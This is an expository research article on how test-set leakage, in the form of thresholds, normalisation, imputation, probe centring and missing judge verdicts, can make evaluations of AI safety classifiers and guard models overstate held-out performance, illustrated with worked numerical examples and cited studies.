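# Fitting thresholds and preprocessing on the reported test data: do evaluations of AI safety classifiers overstate held-out performance?

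## How a safety classifier is tested, and how test data can enter the result

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, is a program that labels a prompt to an AI system, or the system's reply, as harmful or harmless. Companies use one to screen a chatbot's prompts or replies, for example to block requests for weapons instructions, and researchers use one to count how often a model misbehaves. Both need to know how often the classifier is wrong, so they run it on a test set, a collection of labelled examples that were not used to build it.

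That last condition is easy to break. Besides the model itself, a working classifier often contains fitted steps, which are smaller parts whose numbers come from data. These include the averages it uses to rescale its inputs, the values it substitutes for missing ones, and the score at which it acts. If a developer uses test examples to set any of these numbers, the test no longer measures performance on unseen data, and the published result may overstate the classifier's performance on new prompts. The open questions are which fitted steps inflate the results of safety classifiers, by how much, and what an evaluator can do about it.

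### From a prompt to a flag

According to OpenAI's guide to its moderation service, the service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, along with a single true-or-false flag for the whole text. Developers can act on the flag or write their own rule based on the scores. OpenAI warns that such rules may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model.

*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) presents a guard for Bangla prompts that uses a model's probabilities to choose one of three actions. The guard refuses a prompt if its probability of being unsafe is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the prompt to review if the model's uncertainty, defined as one minus its highest probability for any label, is at least 0.45. It allows all other prompts. For example, the guard allows a prompt rated 0.40 unsafe and 0.60 safe, because the unsafe probability is below 0.43 and the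 uncertainty, 0.40, is below 0.45. The paper also has a stricter setting for deployment, which lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35 and would refuse the same prompt.

The model is the same in both cases. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, from the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, uses a weather forecast to separate prediction from decision. Estimating the chance of rain is one problem, and deciding whether to take an umbrella is another, which is where the threshold comes in. Some guards have many thresholds. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that scores text piece by piece, with thresholds for each category of harm and separate settings for queries and responses and for text with and without images. Someone has to choose each of these values on some basis.

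### Training, calibration and test data

Training data determine the model's weights. A separate calibration set, which many papers call a development or validation set, is used to choose the threshold. Test data are used only to produce the reported result. *BanglaVeilGuard* trained on 1,664 prompts and chose its thresholds on another 348. Scikit-learn warns against using the same examples for both steps, because a model tends to score examples it has already seen more confidently than new ones, so a threshold that suits the training examples may not suit new ones.

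An evaluation can also use a fixed threshold instead of fitting one. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) compares guards of very different sizes at a threshold of 0.5 for every model and category, and describes tuning each model to its own best setting before a comparison as common practice. A fixed threshold can't leak test data into the result, but it can make the comparison unfair, since 0.5 may suit one model's scores and not another's.

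When labelled examples are scarce, evaluators often use cross-validation. They divide the data into folds, say five, fit the classifier on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every fold has been scored. Each example's score then comes from a model that wasn't trained on it. However, test data can still influence the result unless the smaller fitted steps, such as preprocessing and threshold selection, also use only the four training folds.

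### What the numbers measure

Take an imaginary test set of 100 harmful and 900 harmless prompts, and a classifier that its developers try at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | TPR | FPR | Precision | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 890 | 0.60 | 0.011 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 860 | 0.80 | 0.044 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
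| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 200 | 700 | 0.95 | 0.222 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.94 |

The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags, which is 80 of 100 in the middle row. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, 40 of 900. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, 80 of 120. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the number of correct flags, divided by that same doubled number plus the 40 wrong flags and the 20 missed harmful prompts, which gives 160/(160 + 40 + 20), or 0.73. All four measures change from row to row.

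AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR at every threshold, and the area under it is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The test set contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The 60 harmful prompts above 0.8 outscore all 890 harmless prompts below it, and the lower score bands in the table are compared the same way. If pairs in the same band count as half, the harmful prompt scores higher in 84,650 pairs, or 94%.

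So picking the threshold on the test data cannot inflate AUROC, but it can inflate F1 or the TPR at a target FPR. A developer who tries the thresholds in all three rows and publishes the F1 of 0.73 is reporting the optimal F1, the best value over the thresholds tried, and part of that score may be due to chance in which 1,000 prompts were tested.

However, a user can learn little about the flag from a good threshold-free score. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports performance only as AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which also needs no threshold. The values range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The service returns a yes-or-no flag, and a developer cannot determine that flag's false positive rate from these values.

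Another weakness of precision and F1 is that they depend on the share of prompts that are harmful. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that catches 99% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. If there is one attack for every hundred harmless inputs, the detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. In the table above, one prompt in ten is harmful. The same classifier would have lower precision on traffic with a smaller share of harmful prompts, even if its TPR and FPR stayed the same.

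### Refusals and red-team attempts

Safety evaluations also rely on two other instruments that have fitted steps. One is a refusal detector, a rule or model that decides whether an AI system's reply is a refusal. A safety classifier is not a reliable substitute because, as OpenAI notes, it can flag a refusal that discusses the harmful subject. The simplest refusal detectors search the reply for phrases from a list of stock apologies. If a researcher reads the test replies and adds wording from refusals that the list missed, the list has been fitted on the test data, even though no model was trained.

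In red-team scoring, people or a model decide which attempts to make an AI system misbehave have succeeded. When a model does the judging, the verdict depends on its written instructions as well as on any cut-off. *FlexGuard* (2026) prints the instructions for its guard, which list seven categories of unsafe content and give rules for assigning a numeric risk score. Rewording such instructions until the verdicts on the test replies look right is fitting to the test data, just as choosing a threshold on those replies would be. Thresholds can also affect the labels. For one of its training sets, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) marks the point where a reply turns unsafe by sampling continuations, applying a preset cut-off to the share judged unsafe, and requiring a second model to agree.

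### Leakage, and two faults that resemble it

Leakage is the use of test data in a fitted step. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls* gives the general rule: never call "fit", the command that learns numbers from examples, on the test data. The test examples should go through the same rescaling as the training examples, using an average computed only from the training examples.

The same page shows how much a violation can inflate accuracy. It generates 200 examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random binary label, so no classifier can be expected to beat an accuracy of 0.5. Choosing the 25 features that best match the labels across all 200 examples, before splitting off a test part, yields an accuracy of 0.76, while choosing them on the training part alone yields 0.5. With so many features, some will match the labels by chance, including the test labels. Selecting on all the examples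 favors those features, which raises test accuracy even though the classifier is trained only on the training part.

That demonstration is extreme, and it uses the labels. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) separates transformations that use only test inputs, such as scaling and filling in missing values over the whole dataset, from those that use test labels, such as feature selection. Picking the threshold with the best F1 on the test set belongs with feature selection, because computing F1 requires the labels. The size of the effect can differ between the two kinds. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found that scaling and similar steps on tabular data shifted AUROC by at most 0.005, compared with roughly 0.04 from picking the best model on test performance. However, both papers measure the effect of leakage in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so neither can detect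 the effect of choosing a threshold on test data.

The quantity at stake is the optimism of a result:

$$\text{optimism} = \text{reported result} - \text{expected result of the same fitted pipeline on new data from the same source}$$

Two other faults can make a result misleading even when no step was fitted on test data. One is duplication, where the same example, or a near copy, appears in both the training and test data, so the model may have memorised the answer. *StepGuard* (2026) checks for this by comparing numerical representations of the text to find the training example most similar to each test example. For at least 99.7% of the test instructions, the closest match had a similarity below 0.90, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. The paper concludes that near-duplicate instructions are unlikely to explain its results, which seems fair. Similarity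 scores were inconclusive for the accompanying descriptions of software tools, so the team also tested a model trained on filtered data and found no systematic drop in performance.

The other fault is distribution shift, where the test data differ from the data the classifier receives in use. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers for malicious prompts on the internal activations of a language model, using 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary text. Five-fold cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996, and the official held-out test sets gave 0.997. When Fomin instead held out one whole dataset at a time and tested on it, the pooled AUROC was 0.912. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a classifier could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. This can happen even if nothing is fitted on test data. The 0.996 may be a good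 estimate of performance on new prompts from the same 18 sources, and refitting every step within each fold would not lower it to 0.912.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) uses "leakage" more broadly, to include duplicates shared by the training and test data and test sets that differ from the data of interest. For safety classifiers, it is more useful to limit the term to the use of test data in fitted steps, because keeping test data out of those steps prevents that problem but not the other two.

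### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan's article is also the main survey of the problem. They gathered 22 earlier reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together had found errors in 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 affected papers in 30 fields by its May 2024 update. The share of papers affected varies widely between reviews, with 156 of 171 in a review of legal research and 3 of 15 in one of the medical reviews. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, partly because most of the reviewers read the papers and not the code. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they suspect it is a vast underestimate. They may well be right, but the total isn't a rate, because reviewers looked for different kinds of leakage, broadly defined, and several rows don't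 give the number of papers examined.

A paper's conclusion can depend on these errors. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil war that had shared their code and data. They found errors in four, which were also the only four that had claimed complex models outperformed logistic regression. One of the four had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Correcting the errors eliminated the advantage in three of the papers and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUROC in the fourth.

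The list has no row for AI safety. It covers scientific claims that rest on a model's performance and leaves out research on machine-learning methods and product engineering, where most work on guard models would fall. The closest row is computer security, which comes from Arp and colleagues. Their reviewers examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found what they call data snooping at least partly present in 22 of them (73%). They list calibrating a threshold on test data separately, as a form of biased parameter selection, which the reviewers sometimes couldn't judge because a paper didn't describe its tuning at all. When Arp and colleagues surveyed the papers' authors, 62% of those who replied agreed that this mistake is easy to avoid. The 30 papers range from malware and intrusion detection to code attribution and ad blocking. Some of those tasks resemble a safety classifier's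 in having adversaries and rare targets, but the sample is too mixed to give a rate for guard models.

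## Normalisation and imputation fitted before the split

Normalisation puts features on a common scale, usually by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Imputation fills in missing values. Both tend to come first in a pipeline, and many researchers run them on the whole dataset before splitting it. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *Rescaling and other forms of unsupervised preprocessing introduce bias into cross-validation*, read 20 *Science* papers that had tested a model on held-out data and judged that seven had preprocessed the data before splitting it.

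Fitting normalisation or imputation before the split lets test inputs influence the training data, which can push the reported result up or down. The practice seems harmless because neither step uses labels, and *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, allows researchers to screen features before cross-validation as long as the screening doesn't use labels.

### How test rows reach the training data

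Suppose that a dataset has $n$ training rows and $m$ test rows, or $N = n + m$ in total, and that a feature has mean $\mu_{\text{tr}}$ in the training rows and $\mu_{\text{te}}$ in the test rows. Its mean over all the rows is

$$\mu_{\text{all}} = \frac{n\mu_{\text{tr}} + m\mu_{\text{te}}}{N} = \mu_{\text{tr}} + \frac{m}{N}\,(\mu_{\text{te}} - \mu_{\text{tr}}).$$

The last term depends on the test rows. A developer who subtracts $\mu_{\text{all}}$ instead of $\mu_{\text{tr}}$ shifts every training value by that amount. The standard deviation $s$ depends on the test rows in two ways, through their spread and through the distance between the two means:

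$$s_{\text{all}}^2 = \frac{n s_{\text{tr}}^2 + m s_{\text{te}}^2}{N} + \frac{nm}{N^2}\,(\mu_{\text{te}} - \mu_{\text{tr}})^2.$$

Filling gaps with the mean follows the first formula, except that $n$ and $m$ count only the rows that have a value.

Suppose four training prompts have 10, 20, 30 and 40 words, and one test prompt has 100. The training prompts have a mean length of 25 words and a standard deviation of 11. Including the test prompt raises these to 40 and 32. The test prompt is 6.7 standard deviations above the training mean, which correctly marks it as unlike anything in training, but only 1.9 above the pooled mean when measured in pooled standard deviations. If another training prompt had no recorded length, a pipeline that imputes the pooled mean would fill in 40 instead of 25.

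A dataset of only five rows exaggerates the effect. With a random split, the two means estimate the same quantity, and they typically differ by about $\sigma\sqrt{1/n + 1/m}$, where $\sigma$ is the feature's standard deviation. Multiplying by $m/N$ gives a typical shift of $\sigma\sqrt{m/(nN)}$, or $\sigma/(2\sqrt{N})$ in five-fold cross-validation. That is 5% of a standard deviation with 100 rows and 0.5% with 10,000.

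Even a large shift would not change the predictions of many models, as long as the training and test rows are rescaled in the same way. A decision tree splits a feature at a cut-off, and rescaling moves the cut-off with the data. In a linear model with a free intercept, the intercept offsets a change of mean. Predictions can change only in models that depend on the units of measurement, such as nearest-neighbour methods and linear models with a penalty on large coefficients.

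The argument from averages doesn't cover every imputer. A nearest-neighbour imputer fills a gap from the few most similar rows. If it searches the whole dataset and a fifth of the rows are test rows, about one neighbour in five will come from the test set, however large the dataset is. An imputer that takes the label column as an input can also leak test labels into the values it fills in.

### Which way the error goes

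Moscovich and Rosset define the bias of a procedure as its average error on the held-out rows minus the expected error of the same fitted pipeline on new rows. Because this bias is measured in errors, it has the opposite sign to optimism, so a negative bias means that the held-out error understates the expected error on new rows.

The two errors can differ because a held-out row has helped to set the transformation and a new row has not. Centring is the simplest example. When the pipeline subtracts the mean of all $N$ rows, a held-out row's centred value has variance $\sigma^2(1 - 1/N)$, because the row itself contributes $1/N$ of that mean. A new row contributes nothing to the mean, so its centred value has variance $\sigma^2(1 + 1/N)$. The two variances are $0.8\sigma^2$ and $1.2\sigma^2$ with five rows, and $0.999\sigma^2$ and $1.001\sigma^2$ with a thousand.

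In principle, a preprocessing step that ignores labels can still make a test worthless. Moscovich and Rosset construct a transformation that leaves every row of the dataset unchanged, including the held-out rows, and replaces any other row with one fixed value. In a regression where the target equals the input, the held-out error is zero, but on new rows the model does no better than a constant guess. Nobody would use this transformation, but it shows that label-free steps are not safe in general.

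Their first realistic example is a rule for rare categories. Each row belongs to one of $C$ equally common categories, each with its own typical response, and the model predicts the average response for that category in training. Before the split, the researcher merges every category that appears only once in the whole dataset into a "rare" group, for which the model predicts zero. Now hold out a single row whose category appears once in training. The held-out row counts as the second appearance, so the category survives and the model predicts it well. A new row gets no such help, because the researcher made the groups before it arrived. Without noise, the bias is

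$$-\frac{n}{C}\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)^{n}.$$

With 20 categories and 20 training rows, the reported squared error is about 0.36, half the error of about 0.72 on new rows, even though no labels have leaked. On this scale, always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The difference falls to 0.03 at 100 training rows and below 0.001 at 200. In simulations with a higher cut-off for rarity, the reported error could be too low or too high, depending on the noise and the number of held-out rows.

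Rescaling before a lasso regression tends to have the opposite effect, making the reported error too high. The lasso is a linear model with a penalty that shrinks its coefficients towards zero. An extreme value in a held-out row raises that feature's standard deviation, which makes the rescaled feature smaller, and the penalty then shrinks its coefficient more. The model therefore relies too little on the feature when the held-out row has an extreme value of it. Moscovich and Rosset prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this makes the reported error too high. In their simulations, it was too high with 5 features but not consistently so with 10,000.

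Both effects vanish as the training set grows. But an evaluator who finds that the data were normalised before the split can't assume that the reported result overstates held-out performance, because it may slightly understate it.

### How large the effect is

Published estimates of the effect range from zero to 0.158 in AUROC. Roth reports the lowest, from a study of 2,047 tabular datasets. Korkmaz, Goksuluk and Karaismailoglu (2026) report the highest in *fastml*, a paper about a software package that refits preprocessing inside each fold, which they call guarded resampling. Two other estimates fall in between. Yang and Zhao (2026) reanalysed a public set of patient records in *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification*, and Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give an example with 240 rows in *Model validation in machine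 learning*.

| Source | Data | Fitted before the split | Leaky result | Guarded result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth | 2,047 datasets, median 1,901 rows | Scaling | – | – | 0.000 AUROC |
| Yang and Zhao | 280 records, mean of 54 pipelines | Imputation, scaling, feature selection, PCA | 0.9752 | 0.9748 | +0.0004 accuracy |
| Baygin and colleagues | 240 constructed rows | Scaling | 88.3% | 82.5% | +5.8 points of accuracy |
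| Korkmaz and colleagues | 100 simulated datasets of 1,000 rows | Scaling within each site | 0.809 | 0.651 | +0.158 AUROC |

Baygin and colleagues describe their scenarios as teaching constructions with fixed confusion counts, so the errors in the third row, 28 for the leaky pipeline and 42 for the corrected one, were chosen rather than measured. The example has four batches of data that differ in their averages and in their share of positive cases, so leakage could plausibly affect the results. But with 240 rows and ten folds, the formula above gives a typical shift in the mean of about 2% of a standard deviation, and it's hard to see how that would remove 14 errors.

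Roth's study is the strongest evidence on scaling. It runs five-fold cross-validation twice on each dataset, with the same folds and random seed, once correctly and once with a single leak. The results fall into two fairly distinct groups, depending on whether the leaking step uses test labels.

| Leaking step | Uses test labels? | Mean change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | No | 0.000 |
| Numeric codes for categories | No | +0.0006 |
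| PCA | No | +0.001 |
| Scaling, encoding and PCA in a chain | No | −0.007 |
| Stopping training at the best test result | Yes | +0.008 |
| Coding each category by its share of positive labels | Yes | +0.021 |
| Reporting the best of ten model configurations | Yes | +0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | Yes | +0.045 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the features with a smaller number of combinations of them. The effect in the chained pipeline exceeds the limit of 0.005 that Roth states for this whole class of leaks, but the leaky version scored lower, so the leak did not inflate performance. The two ways of coding categories both replace each category with a number and fit that replacement on all the rows, but the one that uses labels inflates AUROC by 0.021, while the other has almost no effect.

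Fitting the scaler on all rows hardly matters, even with small samples. In a separate experiment with datasets cut down to different sizes, it added 0.005 at 50 rows, 0.002 at 200 and practically nothing from 500 upwards. Selecting a model on test results added 0.115 at 50 rows and still added 0.053 at 2,000.

Part of the 0.040 gain from selecting on test results is real, because some configurations are better than others and the main experiment compares the best of ten on the test set with one picked at random. Roth estimates that about 90% of the gain is noise at around 2,000 rows and only about 10% at 10,000, where the gain is still 0.039. That estimate assumes that differences between random seeds are pure noise. The seed result is also less certain than it looks in the table, since a second experiment with ten seeds found an inflation of 0.016 for random forests and none for logistic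 regression, which gives the same model whatever the seed. With a couple of thousand rows or fewer, selecting on test results still appears to be a much larger problem than scaling. The gain also grows with the number of configurations tried, from 0.022 for the best of five to 0.044 for the best of nineteen.

The uncertainty of cross-validation is far larger than the effect of a leaky scaler. Roth computed 95% confidence intervals in the usual way, dividing the spread of the results across the five folds by the square root of five, and checked them against a large held-out half of each dataset. The intervals contained the held-out AUROC only about 55% of the time. Without the division, they contained it about 87% of the time.

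Roth compares two reported results, which doesn't quite measure how much the leaky score overstates performance on new data. A scaler fitted on more rows may be slightly better, in which case part of a higher leaky score would carry over to new data. This hardly matters when the difference is zero, unless two effects cancel.

The evidence on imputation has a bigger gap. Roth lists imputers among the steps in this class, but none of the eleven experiments on the class fits one. Yang and Zhao's kidney study does include imputation. They built 81 pipelines from nine classifiers, three sets of features and three ways of handling missing values. They ran them once with every step refitted in each training fold, and once with imputation, scaling, feature selection and PCA fitted on all the rows. They report that mean accuracy changed by less than 0.006. Changes for individual pipelines ranged from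 −0.009 to +0.014, and on the full set of 400 records, average accuracy was lower with leakage (0.9792) than without it (0.9805).

The leak changed which pipeline came first. Both winners used PCA and a random forest, but the winner without the leak filled missing values with medians and most frequent values, while the winner with it used nearest neighbours. This is weak evidence of harm, because the ranking was unstable even without a leak. When Yang and Zhao repeated the whole leak-free selection inside each of 15 training sets, they got nine different winners. There was also little room for the leak to inflate accuracy, since most pipelines were already close to perfect. The leaky version also includes feature selection that uses the labels, so the study can't isolate the effect of imputation.

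Neither, then, isolates imputation. The civil war paper with leaky imputation is one reason not to assume that Roth's reassuring result covers it.

### What the fastml simulation compares

The 0.158 in the fastml paper is by far the largest figure, and it comes from a simulation with published code, so readers can check what it measures. Each simulated dataset has ten sites with 100 observations each. A hidden signal with a standard deviation of 1 determines the chance of a positive outcome. The model, a random forest with 50 trees, receives a recorded value, which is the signal plus an offset for the site. The offsets have a standard deviation of 5, so the recorded value mostly reflects the offset and reveals little about the signal unless the site is known.

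The leaky version standardises each site's values using all of that site's rows, then holds out one site at a time. The guarded version learns a single mean and standard deviation from the training data and applies them to the test data. Korkmaz and colleagues attribute the gap to held-out observations influencing how the training folds are scaled.

In this design, the held-out site's data can't influence the trained model. The leaky version scales each site using only that site's rows, and the held-out fold is an entire site, so deleting that site would leave every training value unchanged. The held-out site's data affect only how the pipeline transforms that site.

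The scaling in the guarded version has no effect, because it applies one rescaling to the only predictor of a random forest, which makes the same splits either way. If the simulation had tested the usual mistake, a single mean and standard deviation fitted on all the rows, the difference would have been zero. Instead, it compares a model whose inputs have had the site offsets removed with one whose inputs still contain them. The 0.158 difference therefore comes mostly, perhaps almost entirely, from site correction.

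The forest's AUROC of 0.809 is not suspiciously high either, since a scorer with direct access to the hidden signal would reach about 0.86 in this simulation. The 0.809 could still be slightly optimistic, because each test row contributes a hundredth of the mean that the pipeline subtracts from it. One could measure this optimism by estimating the site's mean and standard deviation from one unlabelled batch and scoring another, but the simulation did not include this test.

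The two versions may also have been tested on different data. The leaky figure is an average over ten held-out sites. The code takes the guarded figure from a part of the fastml output that, according to the paper, typically holds results on a separate holdout set.

Whether the leaky version's 0.809 is the right number to report depends on what data the classifier will have when it reaches a new site. If a hospital can collect a week of unlabelled readings from a new machine and compute their mean before anyone acts on a score, then correcting for the machine is part of the system, and an evaluation should include it. The evaluator should use a batch of the size that will be available, keep it separate from the rows used for scoring, and report the result as performance after correction. If the classifier has to judge the first input from a new source, no such batch exists, and the evaluator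 should report the uncorrected figure.

The batch also has to contain the same mix of cases as a batch in real use. Safety test sets often contain far more harmful examples than real traffic does, so this condition is easy to miss.

### Centring activations for probes

Most guard models are language models that read text directly, so they have no table of features to normalise. In AI safety work, the closest counterpart to a classifier with such a table is the probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, like the ones Fomin used to detect malicious prompts. These activations often have a large average component that is unrelated to the property being detected, and researchers commonly subtract it.

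Centring is essential in some methods. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a probe without labels on pairs of texts that answer the same question, one with "yes" and the other with "no". It normalises the "yes" and "no" texts separately, because otherwise the probe could succeed by recognising which word was at the end. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark also centre activations in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements.

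The important detail is which examples supply the mean for the test activations. Suppose a researcher computes one mean from all the examples and subtracts it everywhere before the split. For a linear probe with a free intercept this changes nothing, because

$$w \cdot (x - \mu) + b = w \cdot x + (b - w \cdot \mu),$$

and training can choose the intercept $b$ to make up for any $\mu$. A probe without an intercept can be affected, but only by the small shift in the mean.

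Centring the test set on its own mean uses no labels and doesn't let test examples influence training, but that mean depends on what share of the examples are harmful. For example, a probe's raw scores might average 2 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group and a threshold of 0 after centring.

| Data | Share harmful | Mean subtracted | FPR at threshold 0 |
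|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, centred on itself | 50% | 1.00 | 2.3% |
| Real traffic, centred on itself | 1% | 0.02 | 48% |
| Real traffic, centred on a stored balanced mean | 1% | 1.00 | 2.3% |

On the balanced test set, the mean falls halfway between the two groups, which is the best place for the threshold. On real traffic, nearly all prompts are harmless, so the mean falls in the middle of the harmless group and the probe flags almost half of the harmless prompts. Storing the mean from a balanced training set avoids the problem. The problem doesn't show up in AUROC, which is about 0.998 in all three rows, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves their order unchanged.

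A reader can usually tell from the code which case applies. The function that normalises the test activations either takes a mean computed earlier or calculates a new one from its input. If it calculates a new one, the reported accuracy is for a probe that processes prompts in batches with the test set's mix of labels. This may be acceptable in a study of what a model represents internally, where nobody plans to deploy the probe, but the reported accuracy is a poor estimate for a monitor that has to judge one prompt at a time.

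None of the measurements in this section comes from a probe, so we don't know how much centring has changed published probe results. Roth's near-zero figure is only a loose guide, because Roth leaves open whether the findings extend to text and describes the bias from scaling as proportional to the number of features divided by the number of rows. That ratio is about 0.01 for the median dataset in Roth's study, which has 18 features and 1,901 rows, but about 4 for a probe on 4,096 activations and 1,000 prompts. Shared centring should be harmless even then, by the intercept argument, but that argument doesn't cover dividing by the standard deviation when the probe has a penalty on its weights. The direction of any bias in that case is hard to predict, since it depended on the number of features in Moscovich and Rosset's lasso results.

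### Missing verdicts

Safety evaluations rarely have missing features but often have missing verdicts. A judge model may refuse to assess a reply, return text that the scoring code can't read, or fail to answer. The evaluator then has to drop the case or count it as safe or harmful. All three choices are forms of imputation. If $k$ of $v$ available verdicts are "harmful", dropping the missing ones gives a rate of $k/v$, the same as filling each gap with the average available verdict.

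The other two choices give the limits between which the complete result must lie, assuming that the available verdicts are correct:

$$\frac{k}{v + u} \;\le\; \text{harmful rate} \;\le\; \frac{k + u}{v + u}.$$

The distance between the limits is the share of verdicts that are missing.

*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) is a mild case. The team tested SHIELD, a language model instructed to flag unhealthy emotional dynamics in conversations with AI companions. They first gave 100 prompts to each of five chatbots, and a clinician on the team judged the replies. They excluded two of the 500 conversations, which were lost to technical failures. The clinician judged 64 of the remaining 498 inappropriate, or 12.9%. Counting both lost conversations as appropriate gives 12.8%, and counting both as inappropriate gives 13.2%.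 That difference is much smaller than the sampling error of about three percentage points either way.

Even so, two cases can affect a close comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 had 13 inappropriate replies out of 99, and Gemma 3 1B had 14 out of 100. If the missing Claude conversation was also inappropriate, the two models tie at 14 out of 100.

SHIELD itself also failed to return a verdict on one of the 434 appropriate replies. It passed 411 of the other 433, or 94.9%. A deployed system has to either pass or block a reply when its classifier fails, so evaluators should count a missing verdict from a classifier under test as whatever the product would do. If the product passes the reply, the rate stays at 94.9%, and if it blocks the reply, the rate falls to 94.7%. A judge that only measures how often a model misbehaves doesn't pass or block replies, so for such a judge it is safer to report the two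 limits.

The limits matter more when failures are common. Suppose 50 of 500 verdicts are missing and 58 of the other 450 are "harmful". Dropping the missing cases again gives 12.9%, but the true rate could be from 11.6% to 21.6%. A five-point difference between two models would then not show which one is safer.

Dropping failed cases would still give the right rate on average if failures were unrelated to content. That is plausible for network faults but much less so for refusals, since a judge model seems more likely to refuse when the reply is harmful. If 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and the judge fails on 30% of those and 2% of the rest, it returns 70 "harmful" verdicts out of 952. An evaluator who drops the failures then reports 7.4% instead of 10%. Counting all the failures as harmless or all as harmful gives limits of 7.0% and 11.8%, which include the true rate.

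In Yang and Zhao's kidney data, missing values were closely related to the outcome. Patients with the disease lacked 3.6 of the 24 measurements on average, against 0.7 for the others. A classifier given only which measurements were missing reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. Keeping only complete records cut the share of patients with the disease from 62.5% to 27.7% in the development sample. This made the task easier by removing the harder cases, and eight of the 27 pipelines tested on complete records scored perfectly. An evaluator who drops every reply that a judge couldn't handle may also be removing the harder cases.

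The choice of rule can also become leakage in the strict sense. If an evaluator tries all three treatments and keeps the one with the most favourable rate, the test data have determined part of the pipeline, as they do when someone picks a threshold on the test set. Fixing the rule in advance prevents this, though it does not make the rule correct. None of the studies here compares the three treatments on a real safety benchmark, so the size of the effect on published results remains unmeasured. If an evaluation reports the number of missing verdicts, readers can at least work out the limits.

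## Choosing a threshold on the data that are reported

A developer who chooses a threshold on the test set uses the test labels to pick among thresholds for a single model. Roth's experiments also used the test labels, but to choose among models, which added about 0.04 to AUROC.

A threshold chosen because it gives the best result on a sample is partly fitted to that sample's noise. Suppose that a classifier's true F1 is 0.70 at each of two thresholds, and that a small test measures each value 0.02 too high or 0.02 too low, independently and with equal chance. If a developer fixes one threshold beforehand, the reported F1 is 0.70 on average. A developer who tries both and keeps the better result reports 0.72 three times out of four and 0.71 on average, which overstates the F1 on new prompts by 0.01.

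Real thresholds are less independent than this, because neighbouring thresholds flag nearly the same prompts and their errors tend to rise and fall together. Searching over a hundred thresholds is therefore equivalent to far fewer than a hundred independent tries, which limits the inflation but doesn't remove it.

### A threshold for a target false positive rate

Suppose a developer wants a guard to flag at most 1% of harmless prompts, and picks the lowest threshold that meets this limit on a test set with $n$ harmless prompts. If the limit allows $k$ false positives, this threshold is the $(k+1)$-th highest harmless score. The guard flags every prompt that scores above it, and the developer reports a false positive rate of $k/n$.

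A threshold set at a harmless prompt's score has a true FPR of $u$, the share of all harmless prompts from the same source that score higher. A random harmless prompt is as likely to score in the top 1% as in any other 1%, so $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, however the scores are distributed.

The highest score has the smallest $u$. A threshold at score number $k+1$ from the top therefore has a true FPR equal to the number in place $k+1$ from the bottom among $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1. Call it $F$. It is at most $x$ exactly when at least $k+1$ of the $n$ numbers are at most $x$, and each number is at most $x$ with probability $x$, so

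$$P(F \le x) = \sum_{j=k+1}^{n} \binom{n}{j} x^{j} (1-x)^{n-j}.$$

Differentiating this sum cancels all but one term and leaves the density

$$\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k-1)!}\; x^{k} (1-x)^{n-k-1},$$

which is the Beta$(k+1,\, n-k)$ distribution. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, state the same result for the share of new scores at or below a threshold, counting from the lowest score instead of the highest. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives it with the same step from scores to uniform random numbers.

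The mean has a shorter proof. Add one new harmless prompt to the $n$ old ones. It is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, and the guard flags it if it lands in one of the top $k+1$. The expected FPR is therefore

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}.$$

| Harmless prompts | Above the threshold | Reported FPR | Expected true FPR | Middle 90% of true FPRs | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% |
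|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 1.98% | 0.36% to 4.66% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1.10% | 0.62% to 1.69% | 58% |
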